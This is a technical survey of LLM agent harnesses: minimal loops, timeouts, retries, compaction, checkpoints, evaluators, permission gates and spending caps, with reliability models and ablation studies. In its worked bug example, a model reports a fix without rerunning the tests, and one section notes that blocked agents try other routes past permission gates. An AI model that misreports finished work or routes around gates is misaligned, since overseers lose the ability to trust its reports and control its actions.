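# Minimal Agent Loops and Scaffolded Harnesses: How Much Control Structure LLM Agents Still Need

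## How an agent loop works and what a harness adds

A large language model (LLM) reads text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM inside a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model so that it can specify the next action. Coding assistants like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do many research and customer-support agents. The program can be a dozen lines long or a large product with its own database, error handling and permission system.

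The harness is all the software around the model. It turns the model's output into actions and governs the run. Many writers call it a "scaffold" instead. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) puts one model into four open-source harnesses and gets four quite different agents. Researchers who compare harnesses do the same under stricter conditions, holding fixed the model, which they call the backbone.

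In an agent, the output of a language model determines what happens next and how many steps there are. A program is not an agent if a programmer has fixed its steps and their order, even if it calls models at several of them. Bowne-Anderson, in an essay that O'Reilly republished, gives the example of software that transcribes each sales call, extracts the customer's details and files them in a database.

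Builders disagree about how much software a capable model needs around it. Ball (2025), in *How to Build an Agent*, wrote a code-editing agent in under 400 lines and summed it up as "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens". Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, thinks the leading models have become so similar that the harness often determines which one works better.

### Tool calls and the context window

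A tool call is a structured request from the model for an action that software outside the model carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness includes a list of tools in every request to the model, with each tool's name, description and parameters. The model may respond by calling the "shell" tool with the command "cat README.md" and a working directory as arguments. The harness then runs the command and adds its output to the conversation.

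The model also keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. The conversation and the model's reply must together fit in the context window, which limits the number of tokens (short words or pieces of words) the model can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, enough to fill the window.

Resending the conversation with every call also makes the total number of tokens sent grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. If each cycle adds *k* tokens, the *n*th call sends about *nk*, and *n* calls together send *kn*(*n*+1)/2. After a hundred cycles of 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million. Providers reduce the computation this requires by caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the old one, they reuse the earlier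 computation, so the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. A harness loses that saving if it reorders its tool list during a run, as an early version of Codex did.

### The ReAct cycle

Most agents follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting"), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At each step, an agent has a context made of all earlier observations and actions, and picks an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", joins the context and can guide the next choice, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. On a question-answering task, the model cycles through thought, action and observation until it issues a "finish" action with its answer.

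Using Google's PaLM-540B model, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that had only the actions or only the reasoning. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, acting alone 58.9% and reasoning alone 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, ahead of acting alone at 25.7% but behind reasoning alone at 29.4%. The large gains came in interactive settings, where ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points in the text game ALFWorld and by 10 points in a simulated web shop.

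It is doubtful that interleaved thoughts explain those gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports ALFWorld experiments in which prompts without the interleaving did significantly better than ReAct on every GPT model tested and slightly worse on Claude. Replacing the reasoning text with weak or even irrelevant guidance left success rates level or raised them. These results cast doubt on the thoughts, but not on the loop in which the model acts, sees what happened and acts again, which current agents share. Much of the reasoning has since moved into the models, which developers now train to reason before they answer.

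ReAct also had more control structure than its later reputation suggests. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, and one variant switched to a different prompting method when a run hit the cap. They also described a frequent failure in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

### The minimal loop

The minimal loop, without the caps and fallbacks, is a program that sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool calls in the reply, returns the results, and repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

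```
 1  tools   = { "bash": run_shell_command }
 2  history = [ system_prompt, task ]
 3
 4  while true:
 5      reply = call_model(history, tools)
 6      history.append(reply)
 7
 8      if reply.tool_calls is empty:
 9          return reply.text
10
11      for call in reply.tool_calls:
12          tool   = tools[call.name]
13          result = tool(call.arguments)
14          history.append(result)
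```

Line 1 lists the tools. The only one runs any shell command, which is enough to read and change files and start programs. Line 2 opens the conversation with general instructions and the user's task. Line 4 starts a loop with no counter. Line 5 sends the conversation so far to the model, and line 6 stores the reply. If the reply contains no tool call, line 9 returns its text to the user and the run ends. Otherwise, lines 11 to 14 run each call and store its output, and the program returns to line 5. By the end, the history contains the trajectory, the full record of model outputs, tool calls and results in order.

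The only planned exit is line 9, which the program reaches when the model writes a reply without a tool call. So the model decides when to stop. Nothing in the code checks the work, so the program ends the same way whether the model has fixed the bug or made a confident mistake. Codex ends its turns by this rule, and so does Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. The rule can also end a run by accident. If the model writes "I will now run the tests" but attaches no call, line 8 treats the run as finished.

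Some loops instead require an explicit completion signal. mini-SWE-agent is a research agent with a core loop of about 100 lines. Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* describes how the agent treats a reply without exactly one command as a formatting error and sends the error back to the model. The run counts as complete only when the model issues a command that prints a predefined completion phrase. This guards against accidental endings, but the model's output still determines when the run is complete.

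### Parts that keep the run alive

Nicolay Gerold, who works on the coding agent Amp, uses the term "Kirby effect" for what happens to harnesses as models improve. As Bowne-Anderson reports the idea, each component is built on an assumption that the model cannot do something on its own, and the component can be removed once that assumption no longer holds. Amp dropped its separate planning mode when models had begun to follow a plain instruction to plan and not edit. The argument applies better to some components than to others. Network failures happen however capable the model is, and a ban on touching customer data reflects the owner's wishes rather than a limit of the model. It therefore makes sense to sort the components by purpose, and the most basic purpose is to keep the run from crashing.

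How often that comes up depends on the length of the task. The usual measure is an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the agent itself may take far less time, or more. The time horizon measures the model and its harness together.

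**Time limits on commands.** Line 13 of the minimal loop waits until the command finishes. Changing it to something like `tool(call.arguments, timeout=30)` kills any command still running after thirty seconds. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues on the design of mini-SWE-agent, uses the same limit. Its example of a command that needs one is vim, a text editor that would wait indefinitely for keyboard input. The tutorial also sets environment variables that turn off page-by-page display and progress bars, so that fewer commands wait for input. Codex lets the model set a time limit in the tool call, which helps only if the harness enforces it.

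**Retries.** A retry runs a failed step or model call again, with or without showing the model the error. When the provider refuses a request because of heavy traffic, the harness can wrap line 5 in code that waits and tries again without showing the model the error. Avala AI's *Agent loop*, which documents a full harness, lists this case along with prompts that are too long and replies cut off at the length limit. Errors in the model's own commands should be shown to the model. Lieret and colleagues catch the exception, append its message to the history and continue the loop, so that the model can choose a different command.

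A model may repeat a failing action even after it sees the error, so a **stuck detector** ends or redirects the run when this happens. In code, it is a check on the history just before line 5. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, part of an open-source toolkit for agents, looks for five patterns, including four repeats of the same action with the same result, three repeats of an action that ends in an error, and two actions that alternate for six cycles. It compares content and ignores timestamps and identifiers. OpenHands turns it on by default, whereas OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* is off until a developer asks for it. Either default is reasonable, because a detector can stop useless repetition but may also flag an agent that checks every minute whether a slow build has finished.

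**Compaction and context resets.** Both deal with a full context window by replacing the contents of `history` before line 5. Compaction swaps earlier conversation for a summary so that the same session can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Avala AI's harness first clears the contents of old tool results, and asks a model for a summary only if that is not enough. Raschka describes a harness that saves space by clipping long outputs, dropping duplicate file reads and keeping recent events in more detail than old ones. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends with every request.

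A context reset starts a new session whose history contains only the system prompt, the task and a written handoff from the last session. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, recommends a version of this in which one session gathers the background and writes it to a file, and another reads the file and begins the real work. A person can read, correct and reuse such a handoff, whereas the compacted history in Codex includes an encrypted item that no user can read. But a reset loses everything the handoff omits, including the most recent exchanges, which compaction normally keeps. According to Bowne-Anderson, compaction was standard at first, then handoffs took over, and stronger models have since brought compaction back.

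**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved state of the work or the session from which a run can resume or roll back. In the listing, one more line after line 14 would create a checkpoint by writing `history` to disk. Codex stores conversations in a small database. They survive restarts, and users can resume, fork or roll them back (Vaughan, 2026, *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code*). A saved conversation does not contain the files the agent has changed, so those need their own checkpoint, usually a commit in the version-control system Git.

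### Parts that help the model do the task

**Planning and task splitting.** The lightest planning aid is an extra entry in line 1. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, which then stays in the history as a reminder. Task splitting goes further by letting one tool call start a second loop. Anthropic's subagents begin with an empty conversation and return only their final answer, so the main agent's context gains a summary instead of everything the subagent read. Raschka adds that a subagent needs limits, such as read-only access and a restriction on starting its own subagents, because otherwise several agents end up duplicating work and touching the same files.

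Zechner, speaking from his own experience as a builder, disputes the value of both aids. He finds that to-do lists confuse models more often than they help, because they add state that the model has to keep up to date. He also objects that subagents hide their work from the user, so there is no full conversation to inspect when one goes wrong.

**Evaluators and forced continuation.** An evaluator is a separate model call or agent that judges the work before the harness accepts it. Forced continuation is a harness rule that sends the model back to work when it tries to end its turn. The two often come together, and then they replace lines 8 and 9:

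```
if reply.tool_calls is empty:
    verdict = evaluate(task, history)
    if verdict.accepted:
        return reply.text
    history.append(verdict.reasons)
    continue
```

Review by a model and forced continuation can each exist without the other. Zechner has his agent start a second copy of itself to review code, but no one has to act on the reviewer's findings. A harness can also force the agent to continue without using a model as judge, for example by running the test suite and keeping the agent working until it passes. *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, an essay on the deeplearning.ai site, describes working until a condition is met as the key idea of agentic coding loops, and lists writing that condition among the hard parts.

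This addition changes the minimal loop more than any other because the model no longer makes the final decision about when to stop. If the condition is impossible to meet, the run continues until something else ends it, a danger that the minimal loop mostly avoids.

### Parts that limit what the agent may do

**Permission gates.** A permission gate blocks an action until a person, a rule or a classifier allows it. It sits just before line 13. Raschka's small coding agent checks there whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the path is inside the project folder and the user has to approve. Anthropic offers modes that vary in strictness: one prompts the user about every tool that no rule covers, another approves file edits automatically, another leaves the decision to a classifier, and the most permissive runs nearly everything. Anthropic recommends the last only in isolated environments.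 When a gate blocks a call, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it cannot proceed.

A harness's checks apply only to the actions that pass through them. Bolin points out that Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply to its own shell tool, and that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own.

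Zechner rejects gates almost entirely. He argues that an agent that can write and run code, read private data and reach the network can leak that data in too many ways for permission prompts to catch, and that users who want to get work done turn the prompts off anyway. He calls most such measures "security theater" and tells anyone who is uneasy to run the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine. Anthropic gives similar advice for its most permissive mode. The two disagree about the default, which leaves open whether gates are useful for the more modest purpose of catching honest mistakes before they do damage.

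**Caps on steps and spending.** A cap turns `while true` in line 4 into a loop with a limit. mini-SWE-agent checks both steps and cost before each model call. Anthropic sets neither cap by default but suggests a budget for agents in production, since an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Zechner left out a step limit because he never found a use for one, but a limit soon becomes useful in a harness that forces the agent to continue.

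These purposes sometimes overlap. A spending cap limits the agent and also protects the owner if a run goes wrong. A time limit also helps the model, because the resulting error message indicates that something is hanging.

### One bug in a minimal loop and in a full harness

In Anthropic's example of its loop, the model runs the tests, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success. Suppose instead that one test hangs because the application doesn't delete a lock file when a login fails. The file, stored in the system's temporary folder, signals other programs to keep out, and the test waits for its deletion.

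In the minimal loop, the model looks through the folder and then requests a run of the test suite. The program hangs at line 13 and never calls the model again, so the model, which normally can end the run, has no chance to do so. No error appears and no more tokens are used, and the run stays stalled until a person notices.

A full harness kills the command after a minute and returns the partial output, which shows the test that started but did not finish. This is the first difference between the two runs. Suppose the model then tries the same command twice more. The third identical error triggers the stuck detector, and the harness adds a note that repetition is not helping. The model reads the code, finds the lock file and asks to delete it. The file is outside the project folder, so the permission gate asks the developer, who says no. The model then repairs the login function and writes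 that this should resolve the hang, but it has not rerun the tests. The harness runs them, finds that the edit has broken a different test, and sends the output back. After one more edit all the tests pass, and the harness lets the run end.

A more careful model would also have done better in the minimal loop. It could have written `timeout 60` in front of its own test command, which does the same job as the harness's time limit. But it might then have deleted the lock file, seen the tests pass and stopped, and the bug would have returned with the next failed login. The gate prevented that by luck, because it was triggered by a path outside the project and did not check whether the repair was good. The harness's check against ending too early is redundant if the model always reruns the tests before it reports. If the model usually does so, the check repeats work on most runs and catches a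 premature ending on a few.

The harness has its own faults here. A one-minute limit would also kill a working test suite that takes two minutes, and the question about the lock file could have gone unanswered overnight.

### Degrees of minimal

Few agents in real use are as bare as the fourteen lines above. Zechner's own agent, Pi, is a current example of what builders call a minimal agent. Its four tools are read, bash, edit and write. Its system prompt and tool descriptions together take fewer than 1,000 tokens, whereas the tool descriptions alone for two popular browser-control add-on servers take 13,700 and 18,000. The loop has no step limit. Commands have no time limit unless the model sets one, so the hanging test would block Pi too, until the user aborted the command. When Zechner described Pi in November 2025, it had no permission prompts, planning mode, built-in to-do list or dedicated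 subagent tool, and it did not yet have compaction. Users can instead ask Pi to write a plan in a file, or to start another copy of itself from the shell as a subagent.

His reasons concern supervision as much as performance. He wants to see everything that enters the model's context, and he found that other harnesses insert text the user never sees.

Yet Pi checks the arguments of tool calls, saves sessions so users can resume or branch them, loads project instructions, tracks costs and accepts new messages while the agent works. *Pi (pi.dev)* describes the same four-tool core in 2026, with everything else available through optional extensions. Grootendorst examined version 1.2.0 in November 2026 and still ranks Pi as the most minimal of the four harnesses in his guide, though it is far larger than the 600-line teaching agent he starts from.

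An agent's size is a poor guide to which controls it has. mini-SWE-agent is a much shorter program than Pi and has fewer tools (only the shell), but it enforces a time limit on commands and caps on steps and cost, all of which Pi leaves out. Raschka's teaching agent is also small, but it includes approval prompts, saved sessions and bounded subagents. Reports that a minimal agent did well are therefore hard to interpret without a list of the parts the agent kept.

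## What theory predicts about the need for a harness

An agent on a long task has many chances to fail, so even a low failure rate per step can make most runs fail. If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result, then the run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) uses these figures to explain the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs from the spring of 2023 that ran the models of the day in a loop without supervision.

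### Restarts and checkpoints

Saving state does not make a step more likely to succeed, but it reduces how much work each failure destroys. Assume for now that the agent or the harness notices every failure at once. Without checkpoints, the agent has to start again from the beginning. Let *E*(*k*) be the expected number of steps it takes to complete *k* steps in a row. The agent must first complete *k* − 1 in a row and then try one more, and with probability 1 − *p* that step fails and sends it back to the start:

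*E*(*k*) = *E*(*k* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) *E*(*k*)

Starting from *E*(0) = 0, this gives *E*(*n*) = (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*). With a checkpoint after every step, the agent repeats only the step that failed, so on average each step takes 1/*p* attempts and the whole task takes *n*/*p*.

| Success per step | Steps in the task | Chance of a run with no failure | Expected steps with restarts | Expected steps with a checkpoint after each step |
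|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 0.6% | about 3,360 | 105 |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 173 | 101 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.004% | about 2.3 million | 1,010 |

On the 100-step task, an agent without checkpoints does 32 times as much work as one with them if each step succeeds 95% of the time, but only 1.7 times as much at 99%. The improved model would still need checkpoints on longer tasks, even though a developer might delete the checkpoint code after seeing the 100-step result. Without checkpoints, it would need an expected 2.3 million steps to finish a 1,000-step task. Saving only every 100 steps would reduce that to about 1,730.

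### Failures that go unnoticed or repeat

On long tasks, the quality of the checking matters far more than the number of checkpoints, because a checkpoint made after an unnoticed mistake preserves the mistake. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *d* of failures, never rejects good work, and triggers a retry whenever it finds a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a step that passes the check is correct with probability *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*d*). For 1,000 steps with a 99% success rate per attempt, the chance of a correct result is 0.004% with no check, 36% if the check catches nine failures in ten, and 90% if it catches 99 in 100.

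The minimal loop already does some of this work, since it returns a failed command's error to the model and leaves changed files in place. For failures that produce an error, the loop and the file system together act as a checkpoint. The arithmetic shows that an agent needs a way to detect failures and preserve progress, but not whether that requires a separate part of the harness.

The calculation also assumes that steps are independent, so a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This is roughly true when a step fails because of a dropped network connection, but not when the step is beyond the model, because then every retry fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of the sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.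 Retries therefore help less than *n*/*p* suggests.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons, to ask whether real agents fail in the way the compounding formula implies. Ord counted minutes of human working time instead of steps and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. This is known as a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

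The model implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is one-seventieth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. That ratio of 0.25 matches the prediction within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents at the time recovered poorly from earlier mistakes.

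If a task is *r* half-lives long, an agent that restarts from the beginning after each failure takes about (2ʳ − 1)/(*r* ln 2) times as many steps as one that saves after every step. The ratio is 1.4 for a task of one half-life, 9 for five and nearly 150 for ten. Because the ratio depends only on the task's length relative to the agent's half-life, people who respond to a better model by assigning proportionately longer tasks will need checkpoints as much as before.

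Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ). The hazard is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every agent came out below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans came out at about 0.37. Ord accepted this correction to his constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With *k* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, an agent would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard, but its 99% horizon would be about three seconds instead of 52.

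Hamilton's curve fits no better than the log-logistic curve METR uses, but it gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. This is a problem for harness developers, because much useful work requires at least 99% reliability, and that is the level at which they most need to know how much checking to add.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

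Whether the hazard rises or falls also matters for harness design. If an agent really becomes less likely to fail as it works, dividing the task among fresh sessions returns it to the riskiest stage each time. If it becomes more likely to fail, fresh sessions should help.

Zhao shows that time-horizon curves cannot settle whether the hazard changes during a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Average success is 60% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. The hourly success rate therefore appears to rise from 60% in the first hour to 75% in the second, although the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that for many curves of METR's type, a falling, constant or rising hazard would fit equally well.

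Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no reliable sign that the hazard falls, and found signs that it rises for several of the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple calculations, *x*ₖ = *a*ₖ*x*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ, with the coefficients listed in the prompt. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot with the open model Qwen3-8B, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to 48. In a follow-up experiment, most of the loss came from the longer coefficient list in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points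 when the task grew to 96.

So *p* itself fell as *n* grew. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that splitting tasks and resetting context have a benefit that the checkpoint formula leaves out. That benefit depends on a correct midpoint, though, and a handoff written by the agent may be wrong. The tasks also involved no tools, and the design cannot separate the effect of a shorter prompt from that of removing the model's earlier reasoning.

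### Computations that need many calls

The arguments so far concern reliability, but a harness might also let a model solve problems that it could not solve in one pass even if it made no mistakes. McAteer writes that "a loop doesn't add capability to a model" but amplifies what is there. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) identify a sense in which a loop does add capability.

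They define a harness broadly, as any procedure that calls a model repeatedly and keeps state between calls. They record runs of the model and harness together, which they call the "teacher", and train a "student" model on the records, a process called distillation. They then test the student without the harness. If the student matches the teacher, training has made the harness unnecessary.

The controlled experiments used two small tasks. The first used Dyck strings, which are sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. Each string had 64 brackets of four kinds. The second was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. The base model was a tiny transformer with two layers and about 680,000 parameters.

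One harness let the model backtrack. After the model proposed a move, a verifier estimated *V*, the probability that the model would reach a valid solution from the new position. The harness took the move back with probability 1 − *V*(after)/*V*(before), subject to a small minimum, so a move that halved *V* had a 50% chance of being taken back. For Sokoban, another harness used A\* search, which repeatedly explores the position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. It considered only the two moves the model ranked highest at each position.

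With A\*, the teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students the same size as the base model never matched their teachers. Those that started from the trained base model stayed close to its level, and those trained from scratch on the records fell below it. Gai and colleagues tried 1,000 to 20,000 records, longer training, four record formats and different mixtures of ordinary solutions, but none of these closed the gap.

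Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher with backtracking, but with A\* they still trailed it by 13 percentage points, down from 65. A simpler harness, which deleted the last four brackets whenever the verifier flagged a mistake, was also easier to learn. On familiar Dyck strings, the student reached 97%, compared with 99.6% for the teacher, but this was only a small gain over the base model's 94.7%. On strings with unfamiliar bracket frequencies, the best student reached 68% and the teacher 87%.

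In a separate test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, longer reasoning closed the gap between accuracy with and without a harness. Gai and colleagues trained a small model to write out the first *L* steps of the working and then the answer. The harness sampled 16 candidates for each next step and used a perfect verifier to pick a correct one. Accuracy without the harness matched accuracy with it only after a jump between *L* = 18 and *L* = 19, when the written steps covered almost the whole calculation.

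### The reachability theorem

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about route-finding. The problem is to decide whether a map of one-way links between *N* points contains a route from point *s* to point *t*. Checking one link is a simple lookup in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Adding gates that take a majority vote gives the larger class TC⁰. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can.

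Finding a route is probably harder. This problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine able to guess correctly can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A TC⁰ circuit for finding routes would therefore yield one for every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, though no one has proved it.

A harness avoids the limit by using breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks the model which links lead onwards, adds the new points, and repeats until it finds *t* or has no new points to explore. That takes at most *N*² questions and an amount of memory proportional to *N*. The student, however, has to answer from the whole map at once. If a fixed-depth student could answer correctly for every map, TC⁰ would contain all of NL.

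A model that writes only a little reasoning is still within TC⁰. If it can write *c* log₂ *n* symbols from an alphabet of *A*, it can produce only about *n* to the power *c* log₂ *A* different texts. That number is polynomial in *n*, so a circuit can check all the texts in parallel with just two extra layers.

The theorem covers much less reasoning than current agents can do. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Earlier theoretical work cited by Gai and colleagues shows that longer reasoning lets a transformer compute more, including standard graph searches. An agent with a shell could also write and run a short search program. The theorem concerns all possible maps as they grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict the map size at which a particular model will fail.

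The theorem distinguishes a single model pass from many calls. A minimal loop already calls the model many times and keeps state in its history, so it counts as a harness under this definition. The theorem therefore gives no reason to add a planner or an evaluator to the loop, unless the model fails to search systematically on its own.

### A mathematics harness

The last experiments by Gai and colleagues used a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. Their harness arranged calls to the model in a tree, where each call at the bottom wrote a solution and each call above read several solutions and wrote a new one. A single attempt by the model succeeded about 31% of the time, while the largest tree, with 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls, reached 43.6%. A student model trained to reproduce the whole process in one pass levelled off near 36%. Increasing the number of trainable parameters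 added about two points, and using a student with four billion parameters closed the gap.

They ran the model with its reasoning mode off. Since longer reasoning had closed the gap in the arithmetic test, the result may overstate what a reasoning model would lose without the tree. Same-size students don't always fall short, either. In *Harness-Zero*, Song (2026) reports that training on harness-guided corrections raised a model's success rate from 23.3% to 44.3%, above the 41.7% it reached with the specialised harness. That model still worked inside a general-purpose harness, so it still had the repeated calls that provide the benefit in the theorem.

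### Will models absorb the harness?

Many builders expect training to take over most of the harness's work. Their argument draws on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which observed that general methods that use more computation repeatedly overtake methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a problem. A planning module contains a programmer's idea of how to work, so it looks like a candidate for removal. Amp has removed its planning mode, and Anthropic has removed parts of its own harnesses. But Sutton named search as well as learning among the general methods that scale with computation. On that reading, the lesson favors a harness that simply runs more search.

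In Sequoia Capital's June 2026 interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, forecast that building one's own harness would stop being an advantage within about twelve months. He said external software is usually a few steps ahead of the model, which then "eats" it. But he also said that "the model" now means the weights plus the hosted search, code execution, containers and agent harness that a provider builds around them. Some of the absorption he forecast is therefore a change of ownership, in which the software still exists but Google runs it instead of the customer. That change matters commercially, but it isn't evidence that the weights can do without the software.

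*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of the idea. In its nearly minimal loop, the model writes code that can call further copies of the model and look up anything in its own history. The paper tests the loop with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on a sequence of 1,284 tasks simulating a year of student life. On tasks that required distant recall, the loop scored 73% at 20–30% of the cost of a harness with a purpose-built memory system, which scored 62–67%. The memory system was unnecessary, but the loop still had two controls. When the context window was nearly full, it prompted the model to hand over to a fresh copy and supplied a code template. It also prompted the model to continue if it stopped before attempting every task.

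Harrison Chase of LangChain, which sells software for building agents, replies that much of the harness code of 2023 is obsolete but that other kinds have replaced it. Chase cites the 512,000 lines of Claude Code's leaked source code, but a line count is weak evidence because it doesn't show which lines help the model succeed. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes how such code accumulates. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, a developer adds something to prevent it from recurring. This makes sense for each failure, but the practice includes no step for removing fixes that newer models no longer need.

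The reply is more convincing when it rests on task length, as in the half-life calculation. As models improve, a given check becomes less useful on existing tasks, but people then assign harder tasks on which it is useful again. Gai and colleagues saw something similar with QED-Nano, a model trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results on problems of medium difficulty, but a tree of 40 calls did. The reply holds only if people move to harder work. Someone who needs the same ten-step report every week can permanently remove parts of the harness as models improve.

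Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that permissions and sandboxing have to remain outside the model even as capabilities move into it. One reason is that rare lapses add up over many actions. If a model follows a rule about file access in 99.99% of its actions, and its lapses are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 10,000 actions. A sandbox that blocks the forbidden files does not depend on the model following the rule, although it can have faults of its own.

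## Experiments that add or remove one part of the harness

Researchers can test whether a part of a harness is still worth keeping by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, which is called an ablation. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a long series of ablations on agents that do machine-learning engineering.

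Most of their results come from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent trains a model on one set of data and submits predictions for another. It wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. Every agent had one A100 graphics processor and 12 CPU cores, and versions being compared had the same time limit. The agents used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 unless stated otherwise. They never saw their test scores, so the final submission was the one with the best validation score, which the agent computed on data it had held back from training.

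### From chat calls to one long session

In the simplest setup, the model worked through a chat interface. It received the task and an overview of the data, and replied with a complete program. The harness ran the program, returned any error and prompted the model for a corrected version until it had a valid submission. In the next setup, the model worked in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, where it could read files, write code and run it. The model had six hours in both setups.

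Moving from chat to session had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and another leading open model, Kimi K3, improved a lot, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 31B benefited. The chat version already allowed retries with error messages, so the gain came from letting the model inspect the data and try things out. This is good evidence for the value of the basic agent loop.

Specialised harnesses for this kind of work usually add a search procedure that decides which earlier attempt to improve next. Brilliantov and colleagues tested four such procedures by running a series of sessions within a 24-hour budget. "Chain" always improved the latest attempt, "Greedy" improved the best one, and "Best-of-N" started afresh each time. "UCB1" picked the attempt *n* with the highest value of

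*R*(*n*) = rank(*n*)/(*N* − 1) + 0.75 √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*c*(*n*) + 1))

Here *N* is the number of attempts so far and *c*(*n*) is the number of times the harness has built directly on attempt *n*. The rank starts at 0 and depends on the best validation score that *n* or any of its descendants achieved. The first term favors successful attempts, and the second favors attempts the harness has rarely built on.

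The choice of procedure made little difference. Depending on the procedure, submissions beat an average of 64.2% to 66.9% of human entries. The largest gap, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.71 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 6.60. UCB1's medal rate was 5.3 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.1 to 11.8. UCB1 may still have a real advantage, since the upper end of that interval would mean about three more medals in 29 competitions.

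The next version, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena, dropped the search procedure and ran one session for the full 24 hours. It won medals in 59.4% of the 29 competitions, compared with roughly 48–53% for the search procedures, and all four differences were statistically significant. Its lead in percentile was significant only over Chain and Best-of-N.

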